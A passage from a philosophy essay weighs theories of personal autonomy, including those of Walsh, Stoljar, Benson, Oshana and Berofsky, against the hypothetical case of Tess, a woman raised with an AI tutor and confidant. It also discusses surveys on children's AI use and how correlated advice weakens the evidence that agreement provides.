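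A more recent reply, from Walsh (2023) in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, is to check whether a person was competent and able to engage with other perspectives when she acquired a value, while she kept it, and as she continues to hold it. Walsh's example is a student who chooses nursing. The student seems independent, has considered other subjects and is happy with her choice. But as a girl she won praise for helping a sick sibling, a school counsellor encouraged her, and most of the nurses she saw were women. Walsh thinks these pressures may make the choice less autonomous, but she doesn't conclude that it lacks autonomy altogether. She thinks it can become more autonomous if the student later embraces nursing over the alternatives.

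This is useful for Tess because at thirty she may be able to question her tutor's enthusiasm for achievement, which she couldn't do at eight. Walsh admits that her approach is "messy" and gives no clear-cut conclusion about how autonomous a particular choice is. It also helps less if Tess is still surrounded by similar systems at thirty.

Walsh describes a woman who treasures her own arranged marriage but doesn't want one for her daughter. We could likewise ask Tess whether she would give a daughter the same tutor and confidant. If she said no, that would be good evidence that she rejects how she was brought up, even if she can't say why. It wouldn't show that she rejects her ambition, just as the woman doesn't reject her marriage.

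### Theories that go beyond procedure

Some philosophers think cases like the Deferential Wife call for a different kind of theory. In *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, Lee (2022) attributes to Natalie Stoljar the view that people who have internalised oppressive norms lack normative competence, which requires true beliefs and critical reflection. Applied to Tess, this view implies that her ranking isn't autonomous if it depends on a false belief, such as that people who put their friends first are failures. It can be autonomous if she understands what friendship offers and still puts her career first.

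This approach gives a fairly definite answer, and nobody needs to know what Tess was like before. But somebody has to decide which of her beliefs about how to live are false. Stoljar's critics object that such theories confuse governing oneself with getting things right. The theories also imply that many people in strict religious or traditional communities are not autonomous with respect to their central values, if those values rest on oppressive norms.

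Benson's later theory requires a sense of self-worth instead. In his example, a doctor treats his wife's excitable temperament as a psychological disorder, and she trusts him. She can still reason, but she gradually loses her sense that she is competent to answer for what she does. Tess would fail Benson's test if she felt unable to make up her mind without her confidant's approval. This is plausible, since EU Kids Online, a European research network, reports that some children worry about losing confidence in their own thinking.

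A companion that praised everything Tess did would instead help her pass. Carolyn McLeod's related theory deals with this by requiring self-trust to be justified, so confidence that comes only from flattery doesn't count. But such theories build in an ideal of self-respect, so a monk who sincerely thinks his own judgement is worthless might fail, even if he chose his vocation with great care. Benson's version may also be too lenient, because the college student could confidently defend her beauty treatments by the standards she has absorbed.

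Marina Oshana's theory depends much less on what is in a person's mind. She holds that autonomous people have actual control over the important parts of their lives, including an adequate range of options. Baumann applies this to Hanna. If Hanna lives where everyone regards competition as indispensable and she can't realistically leave, she isn't autonomous, however much she enjoys competing. Similarly, if schools and employers all required the same AI systems and Tess couldn't avoid them, the systems' pervasiveness would itself reduce her autonomy. But Oshana judges the autonomy of whole persons, so her theory doesn't settle whether Tess's ranking is her own.

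Oshana's theory also has serious drawbacks. She describes a woman living under the Taliban who has no custody of her children and can't travel without a male relative. Oshana holds that this woman isn't autonomous even if she endorses her way of life, and some critics find it disrespectful to dismiss the woman's own assessment. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, argues that defining autonomy partly by social conditions leads to perverse conclusions, including support for paternalism towards oppressed people. Oshana wrote that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve people's autonomy (quoted in Walsh). In Tess's case, other people might overrule her on the grounds that she had too few options, which would leave her with even less control.

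Theories that rely on competence alone avoid most of these difficulties. Bernard Berofsky, for example, equates autonomy with the capacity to choose deliberatively, rationally and objectively, and doesn't require people to identify with their desires. On this view, Tess is autonomous if she responds properly to reasons, for instance by reconsidering her plans when she learns that a job would ruin her health. We can test this without knowing anything about her childhood.

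Competence may well need attention. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers surveyed use AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two-thirds of those use it in ways that offload critical thinking. These students are getting less practice at thinking critically, though this doesn't show that they have lost the ability.

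A competence-only theory gives no grounds for objecting to any particular value held by a competent person. Beth still reasons well, so she would count as autonomous, as she does on Dworkin's 1988 definition. Tess might also reason very well in general but never have applied this ability to her ranking. We could use the theory to judge whether she is fit to run her own life, but not which of her values are her own.

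### Different influences as an outside check

If Tess has no earlier self to compare herself with, she could compare herself with other people. Meyers describes an education programme that asks women in communities that practise female genital cutting to imagine the lives of women who share their religion but belong to other cultures. Similarly, Tess could spend a year with people who have put friendship before work, and then consider whether she still wants to put her career first.

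This would give Christman better evidence, because she would find it easier to imagine choosing otherwise. It would also help with Dworkin's test by revealing considerations her upbringing had kept her from noticing. Her response still wouldn't settle the matter, because she might change her mind only to give in to her new friends, or keep her view without ever having listened to them. It would help to ask her to explain what these people value about their lives, in terms they would accept. If she can do that and still prefers her own ranking, it is much more plausible that the ranking is hers.

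These influences don't have to be neutral. Walsh discusses Huda, who came to the United States as a young child and knows both the norms of arranged marriage and the American ideal of romantic love. She accepts parts of each and ends up with an arranged marriage that includes her own consent and her desire for romance. She could use each culture to question the other, even though neither gave her an impartial standpoint.

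This kind of check works only if the influences differ. In the Common Sense Media survey, 40% of children named ChatGPT as the AI they use most, and another 24% named one of Google's products. Using products from several companies may not help much, since all three chatbots in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues shifted people's priorities in the same direction. However, the experiment gave only mixed evidence that AI makes expression more uniform. It also tested adults in a single session, so it provides little evidence about the effects of a whole childhood.

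A standard statistical formula shows what people lose when their advisers resemble each other. Suppose Tess asks *n* people about her ranking. Each opinion misses what she would conclude if she weighed everything properly, and the errors are equally large on average. If the correlation between any two people's errors is *ρ*, the average of their opinions is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

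*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten friends count as ten independent opinions if their errors are unrelated, but as only 1.8 if they have all grown up with similar systems and *ρ* is 0.5 (an invented figure). At that value, no number of friends could count as more than two. If they all agreed that she is right to put her career first, she would naturally be reassured, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

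Parents could offer a different view, although they may use the same AI systems. They also seem to be talking to their children less about what the children do online. In a 19-country study by EU Kids Online (2026), half of children said their parents talk to them about this, down from 66% in 2020.

A value is no less a person's own because other people had similar influences. Most parents love their children, and each parent's love is still their own. But if nearly everyone grows up with similar AI systems, it will be harder to find out which values people would keep after seeing the alternatives, and researchers will lose their comparison group. For now, schools and countries are adopting these systems at different times, so researchers can compare children who grow up with them to children who don't, and follow both groups into adulthood.
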